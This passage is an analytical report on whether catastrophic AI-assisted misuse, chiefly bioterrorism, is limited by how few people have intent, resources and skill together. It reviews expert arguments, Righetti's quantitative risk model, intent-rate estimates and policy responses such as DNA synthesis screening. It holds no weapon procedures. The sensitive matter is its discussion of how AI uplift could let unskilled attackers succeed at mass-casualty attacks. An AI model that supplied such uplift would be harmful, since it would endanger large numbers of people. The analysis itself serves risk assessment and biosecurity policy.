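# Is catastrophic misuse of AI limited by how few people are both willing and able to attack?

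## The argument that too few people could do it

Misuse of AI means using an AI system to do harm on purpose. Most of it is small in scale, such as fraud and faked images. Catastrophic misuse means using AI to help kill very large numbers of people or do comparable damage, most plausibly with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers, company heads and security officials disagree about how likely this is. Much of their disagreement is about how many people are both willing and able to do it, and whether AI increases that number.

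The AI systems at issue here are narrow tools, meaning that they are very strong at some tasks and act towards goals a person sets, with no aims of their own. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a clear example. It has produced more than 200 million predictions, but their usefulness depends heavily on who is using them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and could make little of the results. Chatbots, and the software agents that companies build on them, cover far more ground, but the question of who is using them still applies as long as they pursue a goal that someone gave them.

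In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of AI systems with intentions of their own. He asks the reader to imagine a huge population of brilliant AI systems that simply follow instructions, and compares them to "a country of mercenaries". Like mercenaries, these systems would have skill but no cause of their own, so how dangerous they were would depend on who used them. This is why arguments about AI as a tool quickly turn to the people who might use it.

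Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least tens of thousands of people or does comparable damage. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 272 researchers rated AI risks against a different threshold of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which an event that killed nobody could meet. Terrorists using disease or poison have come nowhere near either threshold. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 14 with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. So a successful small attack is weak evidence that anyone could carry out a catastrophic one.

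### The premises

The scarcity argument is that catastrophic misuse is limited because few people combine intent, resources and skill. Its steps are as follows.

1. To cause a catastrophe with a narrow tool, a single actor (a person or a group) must have intent, resources and skill.
2. Each of the three is rare.
3. They seldom coincide in the same actor.
4. AI tools do not change this enough to matter.
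5. So the risk of catastrophic misuse stays small.

Resources here cover money, equipment, materials, time and helpers. Skill covers both what a person can learn from reading and what they can learn only through practice. An actor who has everything on the list is a capable malicious actor. The argument is a claim about how many such actors exist.

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". His answer is that most people do not want to do it and have other things to do. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observes that people who have the skill to use a bioweapon do not necessarily want to. Neither of them claims that this removes the danger. Asked how far off an AI-designed killer pathogen might be, Manheim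 said he was not sure, and that this was "very, very worrying".

The most specific defence of the premise about AI is Abi Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. They consider bioweapons hard to make and poorly suited to almost any purpose. Olvera writes that AI does lower some of the barriers, but that the same help with planning and logistics also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so an attacker who weighs the options has no new reason to choose disease. This is a better argument than simply asserting that chatbots are useless, because Olvera accepts that the tools help and still expects little change in what attackers do. However, it applies only to attackers who weigh their options in that way, and only to biological weapons. If AI makes cyberattacks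 easier too, the argument gives no reason to worry less about them.

Two experts whom Olvera consulted tried to estimate how many Americans have both the facilities and the expertise to misuse viral genomes. One arrived at a figure that could run into the tens of thousands, the other at fewer than a hundred. Their estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, though the argument tends to treat the rarity of the skill as obvious.

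Intent and skill can each be rare without the combination being rarer still. If one person in a thousand has the intent and one in a thousand has the skill, then one in a million has both only if the two are unrelated. The true number is lower if skilled people are less inclined to kill than others, as Amodei believes, and higher if a strong wish to kill drives people to acquire the skill.

The argument also depends more than it seems to on the phrase "a single actor." People have always been able to get skills they lack by hiring or recruiting an expert. An AI assistant is another source of skill, and unlike a hired expert, it has no conscience that might lead it to call the police, unless its developer has built in something that serves the same purpose. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether attackers must have the skill themselves or can rely on a tool for it.

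### How small is "small"?

The conclusion that the risk "stays small" can mean at least three things. The impossibility claim is that people directing narrow tools cannot cause a catastrophe. The rarity claim is that they can, but will do so very rarely, however good the tools become. The conditional claim is that such catastrophes will be rare only while skill stays scarce.

These claims support different conclusions. A single capable malicious actor is enough to refute the impossibility claim. The rarity claim could still be true in that case, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If, for illustration, misuse caused one catastrophe every two hundred years on average, the chance of at least one in the next fifty years would be about 22 per cent. The conditional claim supports a forecast only when combined with an assumption about how long the skill will remain scarce.

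People usually cite the historical record as evidence. Attacks with disease are extremely rare, and those that terrorists have carried out were mostly crude. But few people had the skill in any of those years, so the record fits the conditional claim too and is not, on its own, a reason to prefer the rarity claim. That would take some reason to think that something other than lack of skill kept the numbers down, such as a shortage of people who want mass death or the unattractiveness of germs as a weapon. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history, which makes it very hard to say whether knowledge is "the actual barrier" or whether something else is. The record cannot establish the impossibility claim either, because something that has never happened may still be possible.

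*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a sceptical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concludes only that AI "in its current configurations" is unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons "in the next few years". Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. Its strongest evidence concerns skill: if such weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded, and learning to handle living pathogens is a bigger obstacle than obtaining them.

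People who repeat the argument tend to drop its qualifications. Olvera wrote that new technologies "can shift the math" and gave automated laboratories as an example, but a commenter took the essay as support for the view that this had always been "a strange fear". Amodei describes a similar pattern over a longer period. By his account, sceptics in 2023 dismissed the danger because chatbots added nothing to what Google could find, and when that stopped being true, they dismissed it because chatbots could not help with the whole process. Amodei has an interest in the matter, since his company sells the models, and he does not say who these sceptics were. Still, he describes a recognisable mistake, in which people treated each observation about one year's models as a reason to dismiss the danger for good.

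### The reply: skill does not stay scarce

The counter-argument can be put just as exactly.

1. Some people have the intent and could find the resources, but lack the skill.
2. AI assistance supplies skill to people who lack it, and supplies more of it as the tools improve.
3. Nothing in this process removes intent or resources from those who already have them.
4. So the number of capable malicious actors rises as the tools improve.

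If this is right, the scarcity argument gets weaker as AI tools get more dangerous. A tool has to be able to do difficult things to be worth worrying about, and the more of the difficult work it does, the less its user has to know. The premise that skill is rare is therefore most secure when tools are too weak to endanger anyone, which is when the argument isn't needed.

The dispute is over uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other existing means. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have opened the textbook. Uplift is relative, so a large gain can still leave a small chance of success. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Tripling would raise a chance of one in ten thousand to only three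 in ten thousand, but it would raise a chance of one in five to three in five.

The reply is mainly about novices, meaning people without professional training in the field, often with at most a bachelor's degree in science. It is often also about lone actors, that is, individuals or groups of up to about five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The two categories overlap, but a disgruntled virologist who works alone is a lone actor and not a novice. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer's reporter interviewed were more worried about such a person than about novices.

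The best-known version of this reply is Amodei's. He expects AI to break the link between ability and motive, and he holds that a wish to kill as many people as possible, however rare, "only has to materialize once". He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes feasible, but he thinks the risk adds up over millions of people and several years. He can accept that such intent is extremely rare and that few people have had both the intent and the skill, but he denies that the combination will remain so unlikely.

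The four steps establish the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose a thousand people have the intent and resources to attack, but only one has the skill. If AI gives 99 more of them the skill, the number of capable malicious actors grows a hundredfold. But if only five people in the world have the intent and resources, there can be at most five such actors, however well AI teaches. The reply also assumes that on-screen advice can supply the missing skill and that attackers have access to a tool that will give that advice. Someone defending the scarcity argument can dispute any of these points without understating what AI models can do.

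### What company heads and MI5 said in 2026

In early June 2026 the reply spread from essays to an open letter. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Scientists, national security officials and executives of synthetic DNA companies also signed it, according to Quartz (2026), and the policy groups Foundation for American Innovation and Institute for Progress organised it. The signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers which have kept biological weapons from bad actors "will meaningfully erode". Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted that sentence to the White House science office on 24 June.

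The letter's signatories asked Congress to make suppliers of made-to-order DNA and RNA keep records and screen orders for attempts to buy the makings of a dangerous pathogen. This remedy is more telling than the letter's warning, because it means, in the terms of the scarcity argument, that they expect skill may stop being scarce and want to keep the materials scarce instead. The proposal makes sense even if the erosion of knowledge barriers is only a possibility. A slightly cynical reading is possible, since the heads of AI companies were asking for a rule that binds a different industry, but the signatories also included Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised inflated claims about AI.

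Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the same worry in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) summarised his greatest concern about the misuse of AI as the possibility that terrorists might develop bioweapons or even create new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported that he said this had not yet happened. He warned that without effective guardrails from governments, "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift in the AI era". He also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre.

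McCallum had evidence that essayists lack, because MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, Reuters reported. So at least some people who intend to attack do use AI, which had been open to doubt. This doesn't show that they are turning to biological weapons, and Olvera's practitioners would expect AI to help first with the kinds of attack terrorists already prefer.

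## Estimating the number of attackers step by step

How far AI raises the number of capable malicious actors depends on several quantities, and without numbers it can be hard to tell which matters most. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates these quantities for one kind of attack, in which a lone actor makes a virus and deliberately starts an epidemic with it. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a threshold slightly below the one this report uses for a catastrophe.

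### Six factors

His estimate of deaths per year is the product of six factors:

1. People: everyone in a group who could afford the equipment, at roughly $10,000 to $100,000.
2. Laboratory success: the share of them who could produce a known virus about as difficult as influenza, given a working laboratory, no interference from the police and as much effort as such people would really make.
3. Operational success: the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where they must obtain materials, set up the laboratory, escape notice and release the virus.
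4. Intent rate: the share of people who would start a serious attempt in a given year, meaning at least a month of work.
5. Chance of an epidemic: the chance that the released virus kills more than 10,000 people.
6. Deaths: the average number of deaths if it does.

The first three factors together give the number of people who could attack. Multiplying that number by the intent rate gives the expected number of capable malicious actors per year, and the fifth factor converts this into the annual chance of an epidemic.

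Righetti divides potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. He then estimates the factors for a baseline and for a future AI system that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, the system would have to add ten percentage points to the share of people with science bachelor's degrees who can produce an influenza virus within three months. It would also have to help them write attack plans that security experts score at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study at the research institute RAND. The estimate for the AI system does not account for any new safeguards.

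| | Biology PhDs | Science bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People who could attack | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Intent rate, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attackers to expect per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

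The arrows run from the baseline to the AI case. For the biology PhDs at baseline, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 people who could attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, that makes 0.0060 capable attackers a year. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.0087 a year, or one every 115 years. Each capable attacker has a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.17 per cent a year. In the AI case, the total rises to 0.069 capable attackers a year, or one every 14 or 15 years, and the chance of an epidemic to 1.4 per cent a year.

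Righetti's headline results are a little lower, at 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. They come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values together and repeats this 100,000 times. The table uses the inputs from his summary, which differ slightly from those in the body of his report. In the body, he puts operational success at 65 per cent for biology PhDs and 26 per cent for the "others", whose baseline laboratory success is 0.05 per cent. Multiplying those figures gives 0.15 per cent at baseline.

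The summary also mislabels the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the body, Righetti defines and uses this factor as the share who succeed. The error is easy to miss because taking the label literally gives almost the same total, though it cuts the biology PhDs' share of the expected attacks by about half.

### Who the attackers would be

These figures suggest that many people have the necessary skill, contrary to the scarcity argument's premise that skill is rare. On the point estimates, about 150,000 people could already carry out the attack, and Righetti's simulation gives 89,000. That is much closer to the higher of the two guesses Olvera collected than to the lower. At baseline, the expected number of attackers is so small because the intent rate is below one in a million in every group.

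Biology PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand people in the model but account for about 70 per cent of expected attacks at baseline. In the AI case their share falls below 20 per cent, even though the number of them who could attack doubles. It falls because laboratory success rises elevenfold among people with science bachelor's degrees, who outnumber biology PhDs by 133 to one. So the experts who told Transformer that they worried more about a disgruntled virologist than about novices could be right today but wrong if AI becomes a good laboratory teacher.

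The 70 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that someone with a biology PhD is ten times as likely to attempt this as someone with a science bachelor's degree. If both groups had the bachelor's group's rate of intent, the baseline risk would fall from 0.17 to about 0.065 per cent a year, while the risk with AI would fall only from 1.4 to 1.2 per cent. AI would then increase the risk by a larger factor, because the baseline would be lower.

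In the AI case, Righetti raises skill and also doubles the intent rate of the two less expert groups, since people who know that AI has improved their chances may be more willing to try. Without this doubling, the estimated risk is about 0.8 per cent a year. The gain in skill alone therefore multiplies the baseline risk by almost five, and the extra intent raises it by a further 70 per cent. One of his reviewers considered making the same change to intent but rejected it as "too speculative", and two others raised the point. Someone defending the scarcity argument can reject the doubling too, but the almost fivefold increase remains unless they also dispute the assumed gain in laboratory skill.

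Operational success, by contrast, stays the same in the AI case because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI helps with planning, which is the subject of one of the two tests, but people who need AI to succeed in the laboratory are likely to be less capable in general than the few who succeed without it.

Because the factors multiply, changing two of them together can have a much larger effect than changing either alone. When Righetti raised the laboratory success rate of people with science bachelor's degrees to 10 per cent and changed nothing else, the simulated death toll stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their intent rate, to one per million, gave a toll below 33,000. Making both changes gave a toll above 100,000, so considering one factor at a time can understate the danger.

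He also examined a case in which AI helps identify viruses that could cause a pandemic. This makes attacks more likely to spread, and deadlier when they do, without increasing the number of people who could attack. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 per cent, but estimated deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### How wide the ranges are

Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent at baseline and 0.15 to 12.75 per cent with AI. The top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom. He is more certain of how many people could attack at baseline (23,000 to 405,000) and less certain of annual deaths (146 to 35,000 at baseline and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI).

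Much of the uncertainty in the baseline and AI ranges comes from inputs that the two cases share, above all how many people want to cause an epidemic. If the true intent rates were a tenth of Righetti's, both results would fall tenfold and the ratio between them would not change. The overlap between the ranges therefore does not imply that AI might make no difference. The model is better for estimating how much a given gain in skill would multiply the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

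Righetti's headline figures of 2,000 deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 in the AI case are the medians of his simulations, although he calls them expected deaths, which normally means an average. Multiplying his baseline annual chance of 0.15 per cent by the 2.5 million deaths he assumes for an average epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year, compared with the headline 2,000. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal curve, the lopsided shape he uses for most of his inputs, their average is about four times the median, because a few extremely bad outcomes pull it up. The average is the better number for deciding how much to spend on prevention, so his headline figures probably understate the case for spending.

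Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Their median was 0.1 per cent a year at baseline (range 0.01 to 1 per cent) and 0.6 per cent a year in the AI case (range 0.1 to 3.3 per cent). These medians are close to Righetti's results, though somewhat lower for the AI case. Individual reviewers differed widely, and some gave ranges for the same factor that did not overlap.

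The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. He compares his results with a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his estimates. On the most comparable questions, the survey's medians were about 0.3 per cent a year at baseline and 2 per cent with AI. He suggests his baseline is lower partly because he leaves out laboratory accidents. The survey is only a partly independent check, since he used other answers from it to help set several of his factors.

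### From one year to fifty

A small annual risk adds up over decades. If the chance of an epidemic in any one year is p, the chance of getting through t years without one is (1 − p)^t, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Over fifty years, an annual risk of 0.15 per cent gives 1 − 0.9985^50, or about 7 per cent. The AI case's annual risk of 1.05 per cent gives 1 − 0.9895^50, or about 41 per cent, with an interval from 7 per cent to near certainty.

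The formula applies only if the annual risk stays constant, which is unlikely over fifty years as AI tools and defences change. If the risk varies, multiplying together each year's chance of having no epidemic gives the chance of having none over the whole period. For example, ten years at the baseline rate followed by forty at the AI rate give a 35 per cent chance of at least one epidemic.

It also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the others, which is wrong for one of the factors. Righetti builds his 20 per cent chance of an epidemic from three guesses: 40 per cent that known virus designs could cause one at all, 50 per cent that the attacker identifies such a design, and 80 per cent that it then takes off. (The product is 16 per cent, which he rounds up.) The first guess expresses doubt about a fact that is the same for every attacker in every year. If no known design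 works, every attempt to use one will fail. If some do work, each release has a 40 per cent chance of causing an epidemic (50 per cent times 80 per cent). On the point estimates for the AI case, treating this doubt as shared lowers the fifty-year risk from about 43 to 30 per cent. That 30 per cent is an average of almost no risk if no known design works and a 75 per cent risk if some do.

By the same formula, the chance of thirty years without an epidemic of this kind is 96 per cent at the baseline rate and would be 73 per cent at the AI rate. A few decades without one would therefore be weak evidence against a risk seven times the baseline.

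### Weak actors, strong actors and the hardest step

Righetti compares people by education and considers only lone actors. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents an earlier and more abstract model that covers actors of every kind, from amateur biologists to governments. The model places them on a scale of power, with many weak actors and very few strong ones. It treats an attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor has to complete. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply as power increases, and levels off close to one for strong actors.

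The more steps an attack requires, the more weak actors it takes to pose the same threat as one strong actor. Suppose that a strong actor completes each step 90 per cent of the time and a weak actor 10 per cent of the time. Over five steps, the strong actor succeeds 59 per cent of the time and the weak actor once in 100,000 attempts. Weak actors would have to outnumber strong ones by about 59,000 to one for a successful attack to be equally likely to come from either group. With only two steps, the ratio would be 81 to one.

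Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological disaster occurred, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. An AI tool that makes some steps trivial has much the same effect as removing them. This is consistent with the shift from PhDs to novices in Righetti's figures, although the two models have little in common beyond multiplying chances of success.

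When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that the hardest step is finding out whether a new organism will spread in the outside world. He thinks this is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He does not expect AI to supply the missing information, because it lies in the environment and not in the organism's design. He concludes that only well-resourced programmes could develop such an agent. Montague also says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors together make up most of the danger, but their abstract says this only of short chains of steps.

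If something like this were true of Righetti's attackers, his estimate would fall sharply, because one factor near zero makes the whole product tiny. With a 0.1 per cent chance of an epidemic instead of 20 per cent, the AI case would come to about 0.007 per cent a year, even counting the novices who had learned to make a virus. But Montague is writing about novel agents with global consequences, while Righetti's attacker copies a known virus and needs to kill only 10,000 people to count. Montague also offers no measurements for his multiples. Experts do disagree, however. When the larger survey asked whether a design capable of causing an epidemic exists, the answers split into two groups, and a middle value like 20 per cent represents neither well.

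### Where multiplying goes wrong

The model covers only one kind of attack. It excludes states, anthrax, chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five members working on weapons. Righetti suggests that his estimate is better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. A low result therefore cannot show that catastrophic misuse in general is rare. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to help them. The sevenfold increase therefore cannot be applied to states or large groups, which have less to gain from basic instruction.

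Multiplying success rates can also mislead when the same people tend to succeed at several steps, just as it can when intent and skill are linked. Someone determined and careful enough to do the laboratory work is more likely than most to complete the other steps. Forecasters call ignoring such links the multiple-stage fallacy, and it usually makes the final estimate too low.

Righetti warned his reviewers about this and tried to allow for it. He started with an operational success rate of about 20 per cent for novices and wrote that he raised it to 50 per cent for those who had already succeeded in the laboratory, but his tables use 26 or 33 per cent. With 50 per cent, the point estimates become about 0.2 per cent a year at baseline and 2 per cent with AI. One reviewer found the two kinds of success "too intertwined" to separate. Another made the opposite objection, that someone good at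 the science may be terrible at keeping it secret. The correction is therefore a matter of judgement, and it changes the AI result by almost half.

Small errors also compound. If each of the first five factors were too high by a factor of two, the annual chance of an epidemic would be too high by a factor of 32. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but a person who is pessimistic about one factor may also be pessimistic about the next. One reviewer complained that they lost track of their own views while working through the stages. This is a reason to ask people for an overall judgement too, as Righetti did.

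The weakest input is probably the intent rate. For people with a bachelor's degree in science, Righetti puts it at one in 33 million per year. As a reference point, he gave his reviewers the chance of being struck by lightning, which is about thirty times higher. Few people can judge whether such a small number should be ten times higher or lower, and his range for each group's intent rate spans a factor of a hundred. The total number of attempts is easier to judge. If the rates apply to whole groups, rather than only to the people who could succeed, they imply that people around the world begin two or three serious attempts each year to make an epidemic virus, and that nearly all of these people would fail.

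## How rare the wish to kill on a mass scale is

Righetti's intent rate counts only people who would spend at least a month on a serious attempt to make an epidemic virus. Far more people want to kill someone. The United States has 5 to 8 homicides a year per 100,000 people, around 2,000 times the rate Righetti gives for people with a science bachelor's degree. The scarcity argument concerns intentions much rarer than the intent to murder, and both sides often treat several of them as the same.

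Most terrorists do not want to kill as many people as possible, because they want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination will get it. Wanting many deaths is also different from wanting to kill indiscriminately. A man who wants to murder everyone at his old workplace may want many deaths, but he cares who the victims are. The willingness to use a contagious agent is probably rarer than either wish, since the agent may spread to the attacker's own family, followers or country. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both wanted mass casualties, yet Righetti notes that they directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person, rather than something like Ebola.

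Someone might release a contagious virus to frighten a government and cause a catastrophe without wanting one. An estimate that counts only people who want mass death leaves that person out. A person can also want to kill tens of thousands without wanting to end the world. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres, a philosopher who studies people willing to destroy the world, separates their aims from their motives. The aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. All four go far beyond the threshold for a catastrophe, so a count of people who hold them is too low for this report's question.

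People also differ in how far they would act on such a wish. Righetti distinguishes those who would tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, those who would press a button to start one, and those who would take steps to build the pathogen. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) quote in *Existential Terrorism*, said that "if there were a button I could press", he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if it meant millions would die. The intent rate excludes people who would press the button but would not do a month's work.

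### Why so few people try

The anthrax letters of 2001 were the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to kill anyone, according to Olvera. The others she lists are a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of fruit flies to damage Californian crops, and two attempts with letters containing ricin, a plant poison. The Salmonella and fruit fly attacks suggest that even among the few people who have carried out biological attacks, some were not trying to kill on a large scale.

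Many people with the right training have never attempted an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, and attacks remain extremely rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record is too short to rule out a low rate of attempts. Over the 25 years since the anthrax letters, a group the size of Righetti's 150,000 biology PhDs would have accumulated 3.75 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). Even if none of them had made an attempt, the usual statistical test would rule out only rates above about 0.8 per million people a year. Righetti's estimate for this group is 0.3 per million, which is below that limit and predicts about one attempt in the whole period.

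One reason for the rarity, according to Olvera's practitioners, is that germs are bad weapons. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects. Vaccinating the attacker's own side first would reveal the plan, because a vaccination programme is hard to hide. A bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable for almost any real-world objective.

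That explains well why states and terrorist groups with political goals have mostly avoided contagious weapons. It explains much less about someone whose goal is mass death, for whom uncontrolled spread is an advantage. Olvera also mentions two developments that could make these weapons appeal to more people. Pathogens that target people by ancestry or sex, if they ever became feasible, would be easier to aim, and large economic shifts could leave more people disgruntled enough to take an interest.

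Terrorists also tend to avoid unproven methods. Righetti cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of using several aircraft as weapons because of the plan's "scale and complexity". But al-Qaeda went ahead, so this reluctance does not always prevent an attack.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, has bet money on the scarcity argument. In 2017 he accepted a bet that Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had offered on the website Long Bets. Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

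In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, Pinker argued that doomsday predictions are easy to make and have all proved false, and that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely. He added that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that multiplying their number by the fraction of people clever, skilled and disciplined enough to make a superbug leaves fewer still. The multiplication is valid only if that fraction is measured among people who want destruction, and nobody has made that measurement. Rees replied that even one successful attack is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

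The bet came due in January 2021, during a pandemic far worse than the event Rees had predicted. The terms excluded natural outbreaks, so Pinker had won if the coronavirus jumped from animals to humans, and Rees had won if it was an altered virus that leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Most experts thought an animal origin more likely, but the two men could not dismiss a leak and agreed to delay settling the bet.

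Pinker and Rees were still discussing their bet almost four years later. In *Betting men* (2024), a letter to The Spectator, Pinker wrote that a scientist should keep updating a belief as evidence arrives, but a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline. The science writer Matt Ridley reported that month that the loser would pay at the end of 2024. Ridley expected Rees to lose, although he thought Rees was right.

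Neither result of the bet would be much evidence about intent. Rees could have won because of a laboratory accident, since he had included "bioerror". Pinker was likely to win even if the danger was considerable. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, there would be an 83 per cent chance of no such event in the roughly eighteen years between Rees's first warnings and the deadline.

In their article, both agree that governments, and terrorist groups with specific aims, will hold back from releasing a disease whose spread nobody can predict. Both most fear "a deranged loner with biotech expertise" who thinks there are too many people and doesn't care who dies. Pinker thinks such a person would probably fail, since lone geniuses rarely pull off technological feats and complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. His argument is about the difficulty of carrying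 out a plot, so it applies however many people wish to kill on a mass scale.

### Putting a number on intent

Righetti estimated the intent rate from reference classes (groups of comparable events that someone has counted), surveys of extreme beliefs, and forecasts. The results below are converted to attempts per million people a year.

| Evidence | What it counts | Rate per million a year |
|---|---|---|
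| Biological plots | 13 pursuits of biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024, about half by people with degrees | 0.01 |
| Groups that might have chosen an epidemic | About 2.5 cases, 1970–2024 | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.0025 |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 158, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
| All mass shootings in the US | 845, 1976–2018 | 0.08 |
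| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6, 1970–2024 | 0.3 |
| Extreme beliefs | Estimated believers who would act | 0.0005 (0.00003 to 0.008) |
| Forecasts for non-experts | Median answer | 0.1 (0.01 to 10) |
| Forecasts for experts | Median answer | 10 (0.03 to 33) |

No row measures the intent rate directly. The biological plots are closest in method, but most of the plotters may never have wanted an epidemic. The count of 2.5 cases comes from Rose Hadshar's database of organisations. She judged which of them would have pursued pandemic agents if the technology had been within reach. Aum Shinrikyo was the only strong case, and the six weaker ones included al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Those are large groups, whereas Righetti's model is about lone actors.

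Assassinations, shootings and pilot suicides are better recorded. Righetti treats the rates of shootings and pilot suicides as upper limits on the rate of attempts to cause an epidemic, which he judges are probably more than ten times rarer. He takes the rate of assassination plots as reasonably close to a best guess, since killing a sitting president is, like causing an epidemic, a very specific aim. Pilots need no month of preparation to crash an aircraft, because their job supplies the means, so pilot suicides also show how often people kill many strangers when they already can.

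Righetti based his estimate from beliefs on how many Americans hold views whose extreme form could justify an epidemic. He guessed from the sizes of online forums and the volume of internet searches that about 450,000 do, or 0.2 per cent of adults. He assumed that 2 to 8 per cent of them hold the extreme form, or up to four times as many if such beliefs attract more extremists than ordinary politics does. He used data on American jihadists, the American far right and British environmental protesters to assume that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of these extremists act on their views in a given year. He also assumed that 10 to 50 per cent of those who act would choose a pandemic. The median result is one attempt in the United States every ten years, with a range from almost two a year to one every 180 years. He thinks this is an underestimate because many killers have no worked-out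 ideology.

The forecasts come from the larger survey that Righetti also used for other factors. Respondents estimated what proportion of each group would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. The median answer for experts, one in 100,000, would mean that one or two of the 150,000 biology PhDs begin an attempt every year. Two respondents' answers implied one in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some people misread the question, and he treats the survey as an upper bound.

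For people without specialist training, central estimates of the intent rate range from 0.0005 to 0.1 per million people a year, a factor of 200. Righetti settled on 0.03 for science graduates, which is towards the top of that range and hard to reconcile with some of his own evidence. His estimate is twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, although he thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are much rarer than mass shootings. Some of the gap is defensible, because the intent rate includes unsuccessful attempts and the shooting figures count only completed attacks.

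Part of it looks like a slip. In his appendix, Righetti divides the 32 assassination plots by the number of American adults and the years since the war, and gets one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. In the body of his report, he instead gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, which he rounds to 0.1 per million. His figure of 0.03 is the geometric mean of that 0.1 and the 0.01 from biological plots. Using 0.0025 instead of 0.1 would give 0.005, a sixth as high. His overall figure in the appendix is even lower, at one in a billion (0.001 per million).

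If all of Righetti's intent rates were a sixth of what he assumes, the annual chance of an epidemic in his AI case would fall from 1.05 to under 0.2 per cent, close to his estimate for the world without that AI. He sets his rates above the database counts because he thinks the databases miss many attempts.

### What the record may miss

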